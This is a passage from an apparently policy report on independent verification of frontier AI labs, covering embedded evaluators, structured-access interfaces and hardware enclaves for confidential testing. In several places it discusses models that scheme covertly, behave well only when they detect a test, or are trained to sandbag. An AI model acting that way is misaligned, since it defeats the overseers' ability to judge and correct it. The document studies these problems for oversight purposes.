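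GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every three months. The assessments would first cover the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. A four-month pilot would only begin to meet that standard. A permanent team could observe how a safety procedure works across several releases, including one that runs late.

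### Whether presence makes selective disclosure harder

An embedded verifier can compare what a company tells the public with what its staff tell each other. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example from METR's work. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators pointed to an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

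The difference mattered because Anthropic used a factor of two as its early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Readers of the public version would have had less reason to suspect that the models had crossed it.

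The case shows that a verifier can correct a rounded-off public statement. But Anthropic gave METR the private report, so the case doesn't show that METR would have found a document the company wanted to hide.

Working on site helps a verifier find hidden documents only if she can search beyond the files the company has listed. If she reads a message that mentions an unfamiliar training run and has an employee's account, she can search for the run and read its log. If her account is limited to listed files, she has to ask for the log, which reveals what she suspects and gives the company time to prepare an explanation. She is still better off than a verifier outside the building, who would never have seen the message.

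To hide something from verifiers who work alongside its staff, a company also needs the staff's cooperation. Several engineers might have to avoid a subject for months, and any of them could let it slip. This makes concealment harder, though it is difficult to measure by how much, and the effect weakens if the company puts verifiers on a separate floor or sends a manager to every interview.

### How independent the verifiers are

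Companies have chosen their own verifiers in all three engagements, and they control the verifiers' access and can end it. Critics have objected to METR's social ties to Anthropic, and people who spend months in the same office are likely to form more. Such ties may lead a verifier to soften a judgement without anyone asking it to.

METR is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and in August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It could therefore survive financially after losing any one developer's goodwill, although it would have much less to study if several turned it away.

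Free computing credits from AI companies are a weaker point for METR's independence. METR states that it uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they are partly a general subsidy. METR could reduce doubt about its independence by publishing the value of the credits each company gives it, or by paying for the credits it uses for other work.

METR's published work doesn't read like that of a captured organisation. In May it wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, and in November it disagreed with the company about the warning threshold. In both cases, though, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither criticism gave Anthropic a reason to withdraw a model. A finding that would delay a profitable release will be a harder test of a verifier's independence.

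Other arrangements raise more obvious conflicts. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledges the funding problem and says pooled or government money would be better, but neither exists yet. It aims to publish a proposal on government support for embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026.

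Goodfire reportedly turned down a possible takeover worth more than $5 billion before it agreed to evaluate OpenAI's models. Turning it down is some evidence of independence, but a firm that might one day sell itself to OpenAI still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Companies also worry about a verifier that works for their rivals. METR had staff at Anthropic from 12 August and published its investigation of OpenAI two weeks later. METR's internal controls, such as codenames and separate teams, have to keep each company's methods from reaching the other. But if a developer insisted on an exclusive verifier, the verifier would depend entirely on that developer.

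### What bank examiners have that AI verifiers lack

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners on site at the largest national banks in the United States, but these examiners resemble embedded verifiers mainly in where they work.

| | Resident bank examiner | Embedded AI verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the examination | The law and the supervisor | The developer |
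| Right to records | Legal right to examine all of the bank's affairs | What the developer agrees to show |
| Funding | Fees that banks must pay to the supervisor | Donations, or payment from the developer |
| If the examiner finds a serious fault | The supervisor can order the bank to correct it | The verifier can tell the company and publish what the terms allow |
| Later employment | A senior examiner must normally wait a year before working for the bank | Whatever the verifier's own rules or contract require |

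Even supervisors with legal authority can be captured by the firms they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the danger. His 2009 report described them as too deferential to the banks. One manager told him that capture had set in within three weeks on site.

AI verifiers face the same pressure without the legal protection, so they need other safeguards. They could rotate staff between companies, have colleagues who never visit the company review the draft, and ban staff from taking a job at the company for a year. With rotation, however, each new person would have to learn the company's systems, and developers would worry more about know-how reaching rivals.

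Cotra argues that if evaluators give only a high-level judgement, outsiders can't tell whether they investigated well. If they publish and explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can identify evaluators who are too friendly to the company.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the letter that Geoffrey Hinton backed, sets five conditions for all leading AI companies. It appeared on 18 September, the day Anthropic named Accenture. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, whose organisations stand to gain from better terms.

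1. Verifiers are independent and keep full editorial control. The developer doesn't own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings.
2. The developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Verifiers can describe their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the board without a filter. The developer may remove information only for a limited time and to protect specific interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
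4. The developer can't retaliate for an unflattering result. Verifiers have protection against lawsuits and funding that would continue after a dispute.
5. Access for the evaluation matches that of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. It covers systems, data, tools, offices and candid one-to-one conversations, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

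None of the three engagements meets all five.

| Condition | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, METR's assessment | OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Largely met, apart from free credits to METR | Largely met, apart from free credits | Varies. Apollo normally charges the companies it evaluates, and Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several viewpoints | One small team | METR alone, although Anthropic has other evaluators | Four organisations, all working on alignment and safeguards |
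| Openness | Limited, because OpenAI could remove non-public information | Limited, because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, but METR could say so | Limited, but Apollo can explain how the restrictions affect its conclusions |
| Protection from retaliation | Donations protect METR's budget, not its access | The same | Weaker for a verifier that relies on fees |
| Access like a senior employee's | Not met | Not fully met. Anthropic announced broader access in October | Not met. OpenAI offers some of its researchers' resources |

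Accenture fails the first condition because it has so much other business with Anthropic. It might still find faults in a model's safeguards, and its knowledge of how large companies use AI could help. But outsiders should treat its favourable findings with more caution than METR's.

The conditions require access to the board but don't specify what the board must do with a warning. GovAI asks for clear escalation mechanisms, which means agreeing in advance who will be told about an urgent finding and how soon. A contract could, for example, require the board to reply in writing within five working days.

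### Apollo's principles and the choice of claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding verifiers may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that a developer make specific safety claims, which the verifier tries to confirm or refute in public. The principles concern scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer.

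Apollo lists four such claims in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026): training did not reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, no model attempted it during use inside the company, and monitors would detect a model's reasoning about it. The pilot at OpenAI follows the same four claims. Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the other three.

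Specific claims make it easier to judge whether a verifier has done its job, but some are very hard to confirm. One example is the claim that no model ever attempted subversion inside the company, which a single clear case would refute. If a verifier checks *n* randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempts, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean sessions, the rate could still be 0.3%, which would allow up to 30,000 attempts in a company that runs ten million sessions. The calculation also assumes that the verifier would recognise any attempt it saw.

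Cotra doubts that verification is the right goal yet. She argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outside teams investigate freely and produce new evidence, as scientists do.

Apollo's four claims answer the complaint about vagueness well, at least for scheming. Cotra's objection is stronger on coverage, because a verifier who tests only the listed claims may miss a danger nobody thought to list. Embedding a team is also an expensive way to check a list. A sensible contract would reserve part of the team's time, perhaps a quarter, for questions the team chooses after arriving.

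Apollo's rules on money differ from METR's. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a fair market rate. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and it removes staff with a financial interest from the work. These rules are compatible with the Forum's first condition, but they don't make Apollo financially independent in the engineers' sense, because the developer still pays.

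### Whether OpenAI's terms amount to employee-like access

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the November agreements fall short of what Sam Altman promised. He reads Altman's September response to Amodei as a pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In its announcement, OpenAI instead presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which sets a lower standard, and did not mention Altman's pledge. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

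OpenAI's and Apollo's descriptions suggest that verifiers will see only agreed material, whereas employees usually have broader access. OpenAI gives verifiers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will see selected models and training checkpoints, and METR's first assessment covers one training run. Apollo describes its access as "scoped" and calls the project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations.

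OpenAI could reply that this is a first phase and that it admitted outside verifiers voluntarily. Under its agreements, Apollo's team alone may also spend more than three times as many working days at OpenAI as METR spent on its assessment at Anthropic. Anthropic has promised broader access than METR reported having for that assessment. METR's next report from Anthropic should show whether the access announced in October lets the team open records that nobody had thought to offer.

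## Interfaces that run the verifier's tests without handing over the model

Embedding a team of verifiers inside a developer takes desks, accounts and months of staff attention. A developer can serve more verifiers if they stay outside and send their tests through an interface, which runs the tests on the developer's computers and returns the results. This is called structured access, where people use a model through an interface that permits chosen operations and withholds the model itself.

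### From product safeguard to research tool

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed such interfaces as a safe way to release AI products. A file of model weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and a developer that publishes the file can't take either back. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers, it can let people use the model without copying it, monitor that use and withdraw access later. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, which only approved users could query. Shevlane also suggested that developers let academics study the inner workings of private models "at arm's length".

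*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined what outside researchers would need, using a review of 66 papers on AI safety and interviews with 12 researchers. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models relied entirely on a company's interface, but none of the 25 papers on models' inner workings did. This suggests that commercial interfaces supported tests of behaviour and little else.

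Bucknall and Trager recommended a separate research interface with output probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning, stable versions and groups of related models. They left out reading or altering a model's internals, because these were sensitive and the methods immature. That was reasonable in 2023, but testers of frontier models have since done both.

### A fixed menu or the verifier's own code

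Developers can build such an interface in two ways. They can offer a fixed menu of operations, such as "return the probability of this word" or "fine-tune on this file". Or they can offer remote execution, in which the verifier writes a program, the developer's computers run it with access to the model or data, and the verifier receives approved results.

A fixed menu of operations is easier to secure than remote execution, because the developer can check each operation in advance. But the developer also decides which tests are possible. A case study on the British government's website, *OpenMined*, warns that a company could refuse any test outside its menu by pointing to the cost of adding it. Remote execution removes that limit, but someone has to make sure that an unfamiliar program won't copy the secrets it can reach.

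### What each operation can test

Suppose a developer claims that its model doesn't plant security flaws in the code it writes for users. The table shows how a verifier could use each operation to test this claim.

| Operation | What the verifier does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling controls | Requests the same code thousands of times, varying how randomly the model picks its words | How often flaws appear, and whether the default setting hides them |
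| Output probabilities | Compares the probabilities of a safe and an unsafe line | A tendency too rare to appear in a sample |
| Reading activations | Looks for signs that the model recognises a test | Whether good behaviour might be for the examiner's benefit |
| Altering activations | Suppresses those signs and repeats the test | Whether good behaviour depends on them |
| Gradients | Calculates which changes to a request make a flaw most likely | The inputs on which the model does worst |
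| Fine-tuning | Trains a copy briefly on flawed code | How easily the behaviour emerges |
| Older checkpoints | Repeats the test on copies saved during training | When the tendency appeared or disappeared |
| Model without safeguards | Switches off filters and uses a version without refusal training | Whether the model or its safeguards prevent the flaws |

As in the nerve-agent example, a verifier that can see output probabilities can measure a rare tendency without taking thousands of samples, but only for outputs it thinks to check.

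The two operations on activations matter most when a model might behave differently when tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test itself suggests a test, so the answer doesn't settle the matter. Reading activations lets the verifier look for evidence without asking the model.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One model described Opus's activations in words, and another tried to rebuild the activations from the description, which tested how much the description had captured. Measured this way, awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, Opus never mentioned a test. The method also gave readings of up to about 4% in comparison cases from ordinary use, so a result just above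 5% is weak evidence of awareness.

Altering a model's activations can show whether its awareness of being tested changes what it does. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside verifiers need to be able to do this, and notes that testers of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done it. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from deeper access, but its reasoning is sound, because ordinary testing will give a misleadingly good result if a model behaves well only when it detects a test.

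An interface can offer some of these operations without showing the verifier the model's internal numbers. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can train a detector on activations without seeing them, and can switch off part of a model without knowing that part's original values. The interface would return only the detector's scores or the model's changed answers.

The interviewees disagreed about how much researchers could learn through such an interface without exposing the model. One thought researchers could map which parts of a model do what without seeing the numbers inside it. Another thought any such interface would reveal how many components the model has and how large they are. Both could be right, and a developer might accept revealing those details to allow the research, especially since ordinary outputs already reveal some of a model's dimensions.

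### Public infrastructure for studying open models

A system of this kind already exists for open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs researchers' experiments on models hosted at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The largest model listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* has 405 billion parameters.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher can run experiments on a model hosted on NDIF's servers. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that specifies where to intervene in the model and what to do there. The NNsight software turns the code into a list of operations and can catch many errors on the researcher's own computer before sending anything. NDIF's servers then carry out these operations between the model's own steps and return only the values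 the researcher has marked for saving.

In one example, the researchers gave a small Llama model the words "The truth is the" and set three numbers in its seventeenth layer to 10. This reversed the meaning of the model's answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". The same system can calculate gradients, change weights and run training loops, so it covers most of the operations in the table.

NDIF also reduces the cost of research by keeping models loaded and letting many people share them. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips, more than most university groups can afford. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on models' inner workings and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied much weaker models, even though better open ones were available. Secrecy can't explain that gap, but cost probably explains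 part of it.

NDIF is now free for educational and research users who have a US affiliation or collaborator, and a job may take a fraction of a second. But NDIF hosts models whose weights anyone can download, so it has never had to protect a secret model from its users. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) describes a plan to extend the approach to closed models, with an export limit so low that all users together would need months or years to steal the weights.

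### One job from practice data to release

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying private data, demonstrated remote execution on a language model's training data. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, the evaluator wanted to find out whether the model had been trained on documents about particular biological agents. For safety, the evaluator searched for three relatively harmless ones: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza and the common respiratory virus RSV.

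EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were web text, but Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had supplied a non-public set with a lot of material about the three agents. The job followed these steps, using OpenMined's PySyft software.

1. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
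2. It wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. It submitted the program to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes.
4. After approval, the program ran on the real documents, which stayed with EleutherAI.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary.

The program ranked documents by how often they used a search term, giving more weight to terms that were rare in other documents. It flagged roughly 60 documents, none of which the evaluator could read. In the table, precision is the share of flagged documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that were flagged.

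| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of all documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |
| "influenza" | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| "RSV" | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |

The search was good enough to show that the data contained the material, but it would be less reliable for showing that a dataset contains none. If a dataset contains five relevant documents and the search has a 60% chance of detecting each one, it will miss all five about 1% of the time. That assumes the misses are independent, but many of the documents missed here were about products and reagents, so a search could overlook a whole category. The evaluator could not investigate this alone because it would need to read some of the documents.

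The team could calculate precision and recall only because it already knew which documents were relevant. Nobody would know this for a real developer's data, so OpenMined advises verifiers to measure a program's accuracy on other data before submitting it.

Other pilots have used the same software with companies. In a project that ended in November 2023, four outside researchers studied logs of how LinkedIn and DailyMotion users interacted with recommendations. In 2024, Anthropic and Britain's institute tried a two-sided version using only public material, including the GPT-2 model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a 2026 pilot in which Google DeepMind let outside evaluators test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. That pilot came closer to a real examination than the 2024 one because it used secret prompts and a closed model,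 but it relied on special hardware as well as the interface.

### When the verifier doesn't know what to look for

The EleutherAI job began with a precise question, but a verifier investigating strange behaviour may start with only a suspicion and have to choose each test based on the result of the last. If the investigation takes 40 rounds and the developer needs two working days to review each program, the reviews alone will take 80 working days, four times the minimum that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations.

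Mock data can also mislead a verifier who is exploring the data. It shows the structure of the records but none of the oddities in the real data that might prompt a question. If the developer leaves a field out of the mock data, the verifier may never think to ask for it.

Privacy rules can limit exploration further. The LinkedIn and DailyMotion project used differential privacy with a fixed budget, and every query used up some of it. If the total budget is ε = 1 and each query uses 0.05, for example, the researcher gets 20 queries. The project's first researcher gathered descriptive statistics that later ones could build on, which was a sensible way to avoid using the budget on the same background facts repeatedly.

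For models, automatic limits could replace most advance reviews. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an AI auditor looked for planted flaws in models that predict medical outcomes. It could send any numerical code, with no human approval between calls. Each call ran separately for at most 60 seconds and could return at most 20,000 characters. The code couldn't reach the weights, files or network. The researchers kept a record of every call. A program counted the calls that tried to look inside the tool or model, and the researchers then read each of those.

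At one byte per character, 50 full replies of 20,000 characters each would total a megabyte, so a verifier could explore quite freely within the stricter export limit discussed earlier. But the researchers call their tool "a guard and not a security boundary", and a single full reply could contain a short trade secret. A developer would need stronger isolation before running an outsider's code alongside frontier model weights.

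Even with instant approval, an interface covers only the models and records the developer has connected to it, so a remote verifier is less likely than an embedded one to find something unexpected by chance. Where possible, a verifier should explore on site first and use the interface for tests that need many repetitions. The verifier could also develop its methods on open models through NDIF and submit only finished programs to the developer.

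### Delay, surveillance and cost

The government case study describes a company's ability to review code "at their own pace" as an advantage, but this is a serious weakness for a verifier with a deadline. A contract could set a time limit for each review and require written reasons for a refusal. It could also pre-approve common operations, so that staff review only new kinds of program.

A developer that reviews the verifier's test code learns exactly what the verifier suspects. It can also see secret test questions, which it could use to train its next model. Separating the reviewers from the people who train the model would help, but outsiders would struggle to check that the two groups never talk. In the 2026 Gemini pilot, the hardware hid the evaluators' prompts and the model's responses from Google DeepMind.

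A neutral host could approve tests quickly and keep them from the developer. Bau envisages service providers with no stake in the results, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated access programme. But if the host ran the model itself, it would hold a copy of the weights, giving thieves another target. Developers may be more willing to accept a body that decides on requests while the model stays on their own machines.

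A research interface is also expensive to build and run, since it needs computing power and staff to support its users. Bucknall and Trager suggest that it may need to be separate from the commercial interface, because extra security could slow the service for customers. A common standard such as NNsight would let several verifiers reuse the same tools, and a developer could spread the cost across those verifiers. Developers would then find it harder to refuse a particular test on the grounds that it is too expensive to support.

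### What still rests on the developer's word

A verifier using the developer's interface can't tell from the replies alone which model produced them. The developer could recognise the verifier's account and serve a more cautious version. An innocent update could also mean that the verifier tested a different version from the one released, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during the 20 working days before its release.

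Wrong background information about a model can spoil a result. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to a training method, then learned from several credible sources that the model had never been trained that way.

Bucknall and Trager recommend clear, stable version labels, as does Mozilla. The labels prevent confusion but not fraud, since the developer writes them. Comparing results with those from an ordinary customer account, as suggested earlier for fairness checks, doesn't work for an unreleased model. Cryptographic methods might eventually prove which model produced an answer.

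The verifier also has to trust that its program ran unaltered on all the promised data. EleutherAI and OpenMined acknowledge that their demonstration left this unsolved. The verifier can partly address the problem by including searches with known answers. For example, if the developer says it trained on a public encyclopedia, the verifier can search for several articles from that encyclopedia. Failure to find them would reveal a missing or substituted dataset. But these searches would not detect that a developer had removed only the dangerous documents.

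## Secure enclaves and hardware attestation

A verifier who sends a program to a developer's computers has to trust that it ran unaltered on the right model. A secure enclave replaces part of that trust with evidence from the hardware. It is an isolated computing environment designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents, and it produces an attestation, a signed record of the software inside it. An enclave can also hide the verifier's test questions from the developer.

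### How an enclave works

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how enclaves work on current server processors from Intel and AMD.

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. An operator who copied the memory would get scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
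3. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. Engineers call this step measurement.
4. The chip signs a report containing these hashes and a public key that belongs to this enclave alone.
5. An outsider checks the report, then encrypts data so that only this enclave can read it.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the last step. The signature must come from a genuine chip, the hashes must match software the outsider has approved, and the report must include a random number the outsider has just supplied, which prevents the operator from sending an old report.

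A hash is useful only if the outsider knows which software produces it. The Huawei centre in Banbury had the same difficulty when it tried to match source code to the product in use. Trask and colleagues propose using public source code that anyone can rebuild into an identical file with an identical hash.

Large language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs) and other AI accelerators, so these need protection too. A white paper from Anthropic describes two approaches: the accelerator can support enclaves itself, or engineers can bridge an enclave on the main processor to the accelerator. NVIDIA builds the protection into its GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, each GPU has its own signing key, and a service checks evidence from the GPU and the main processor together. The model's owner can then release the key that decrypts the weights.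 Encrypted links can connect up to eight GPUs.

### Why a verifier hides its questions

A developer that knows the test can prepare for it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could train its model to underperform on particular test tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Test questions can also reach a model by accident, for example if the developer logs them and the logs end up in the next model's training data.

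*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the problem using sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information the developer wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information the verifier needs from the developer. *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> are the corresponding sets with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists if *P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty, meaning that each side needs some information the other wants to keep private. For example, a verifier may need activations that the developer guards. The developer doesn't need the test questions themselves, but it wants to know that the verifier is keeping to the agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to watch the test, which would reveal the questions.

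Bucknall and colleagues draw their main comparison with Volkswagen. Some of its cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from details such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running. They suggest that Volkswagen could not have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the test procedure. An AI developer would have an easier task, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

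Some test makers already hold back their best questions. ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of reasoning puzzles because they didn't want to send their fully secret set through a company's interface.

If a test is secret, the public can't judge whether its questions are good, and the developer can't help the verifier improve them. After METR, then part of ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped find more problems if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues respond that an accreditation body could vouch for verifiers, and that developers could help by giving verifiers more information about the model. The proposal to share more information is convincing. Accreditation is a weaker answer, because a competent organisation can still write a poor test, but a verifier could also publish questions it no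 longer uses so that the public can judge them.

A trusted intermediary could keep both sides' secrets without special hardware. The US standards agency NIST has launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in its own closed environment. But the developer of a frontier model would have to let the intermediary hold or run its weights, and enclaves are meant to make that unnecessary.

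### A test with secrets on both sides

Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite pilot, announced in August 2026, was the first evaluation of a closed commercial model in which neither side could see the other's secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists the partners, which included the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit verifier led by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI used unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and the Singapore institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context.

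In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one party starts the enclave and both check its attestation. The developer then uploads its encrypted weights and the code that runs the model, while the verifier uploads its encrypted questions and test code. Each can first give the other a mock version to practise on. The enclave runs the code only after both sides have reviewed and approved it. They also agree in advance who receives the result. The party that hosts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.

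The table shows what each side could see in AVERI's test.

| | Google DeepMind | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Test questions | No | Yes |
| Model's answers | No | Yes |
| Results | Only what AVERI reported to it | Yes |

Each side's code may contain trade secrets, which makes mutual approval difficult. Trask and colleagues propose that each party black out the sensitive parts of its code. Software would check that these parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The verifier could then approve code it can't fully read, knowing that the code can't send the questions to the developer.

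In the pilot, AVERI could not inspect or check all the code, because Gemini relied on Google's own software components and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating system, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

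These gaps matter because the usual argument for enclaves depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not conspiring against the customer. Here, Google was both the cloud company and the developer under examination. AVERI no longer had to trust Google not to log its questions, but it still had to trust Google not to subvert its own machines. This is an improvement, since subverting an enclave takes deliberate effort, while a log can leak by mistake.

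According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a score. The public learned that the method worked but not how safe the model was. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The US government supports research to make such tests easier. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced that CAISI had agreed to work with OpenMined on confidential evaluations.

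### Linking a test result to the model people use

A developer could pass a test with one model and sell another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a system that would let users detect this.

| Goal | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation includes hashes of the weights and the model's code |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to one approved version of the test |
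| Confidentiality | The weights and test data stay secret |
| Transparency | Hashes of the software, model and test are public, along with the steps for rebuilding the software |
| Statelessness | No data from one session remains for the next |
| Output verifiability | A user can confirm that an answer came from the audited model |

The system works in three stages. In the first, which is optional, an enclave compresses the model and publishes hashes of the original and compressed versions, so that others can see that the compressed version came from the original. In the second, the developer and verifier load their encrypted material into a new enclave, which runs the test and publishes the result in a public log with hashes of the model and the test. In the third, the developer serves customers from an enclave that shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the log. Each answer comes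 with an attestation that links it to the test result. To offer this, a developer would have to run its whole commercial service in enclaves, a far larger commitment than running one test.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPUs, so they used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and compressed each weight to four bits. They ran 500 prompts each from MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages from real users to a chatbot, of which 1.78% were attempts to get past its safeguards).

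| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The paper lists the enclave as costing 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but its own prices imply 48 times. The lower figure matches the cost ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave.

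The enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10%. Most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU, and the cost was higher partly because the enclave needed a larger machine. The lower MMLU score shows a limitation of the first stage, which can prove that one model is a compressed version of another but not that the two behave alike.

### Reading activations inside an enclave

The Gemini pilot and the prototype tested only the models' answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), would also let verifiers study a model's internals. The paper uses the term "de facto glass-box" for what is elsewhere called de facto white-box access.

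The design has three parts. An enclave protects the model. A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" provides the signals needed for the verifier's analysis without revealing the raw weights. A controlled export stage bounds how much of the model a verifier could extract. The simplest such bound would be an export limit, which protects the weights but not short secrets.

The proposal also includes a formal threat model and three ways to set up the system, each dividing trust differently between the parties. It describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for use, but the instrumentation interface was only a design and still had to be built and tested.

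*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial of a related system on a large model. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves, so this is a vendor's account of its own product. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It used a tool from Britain's AI Security Institute to copy out activations, and demonstrated controls on access and exports. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so the trial tested whether the system works but not whether a developer would trust it with secret weights.

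### The cost in speed for large models

| Who measured | Task and hardware | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Ordinary use of Qwen3.5 (397 billion weights) on B300 GPUs | 1.0% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second |
| Pour Demain | Ordinary use of GLM-5.1 on H200 GPUs | 6.7% |
| Pour Demain | GLM-5.1 with the tool for reading activations | 33.4% |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance in its summary, but only two of its 14 throughput results were that good. Trask and colleagues give an overhead of less than 5% for the Gemini pilot, citing NVIDIA's 2023 tests rather than their own measurements. Even so, a slowdown of 5% or 10% would rarely justify refusing an enclave for ordinary testing.

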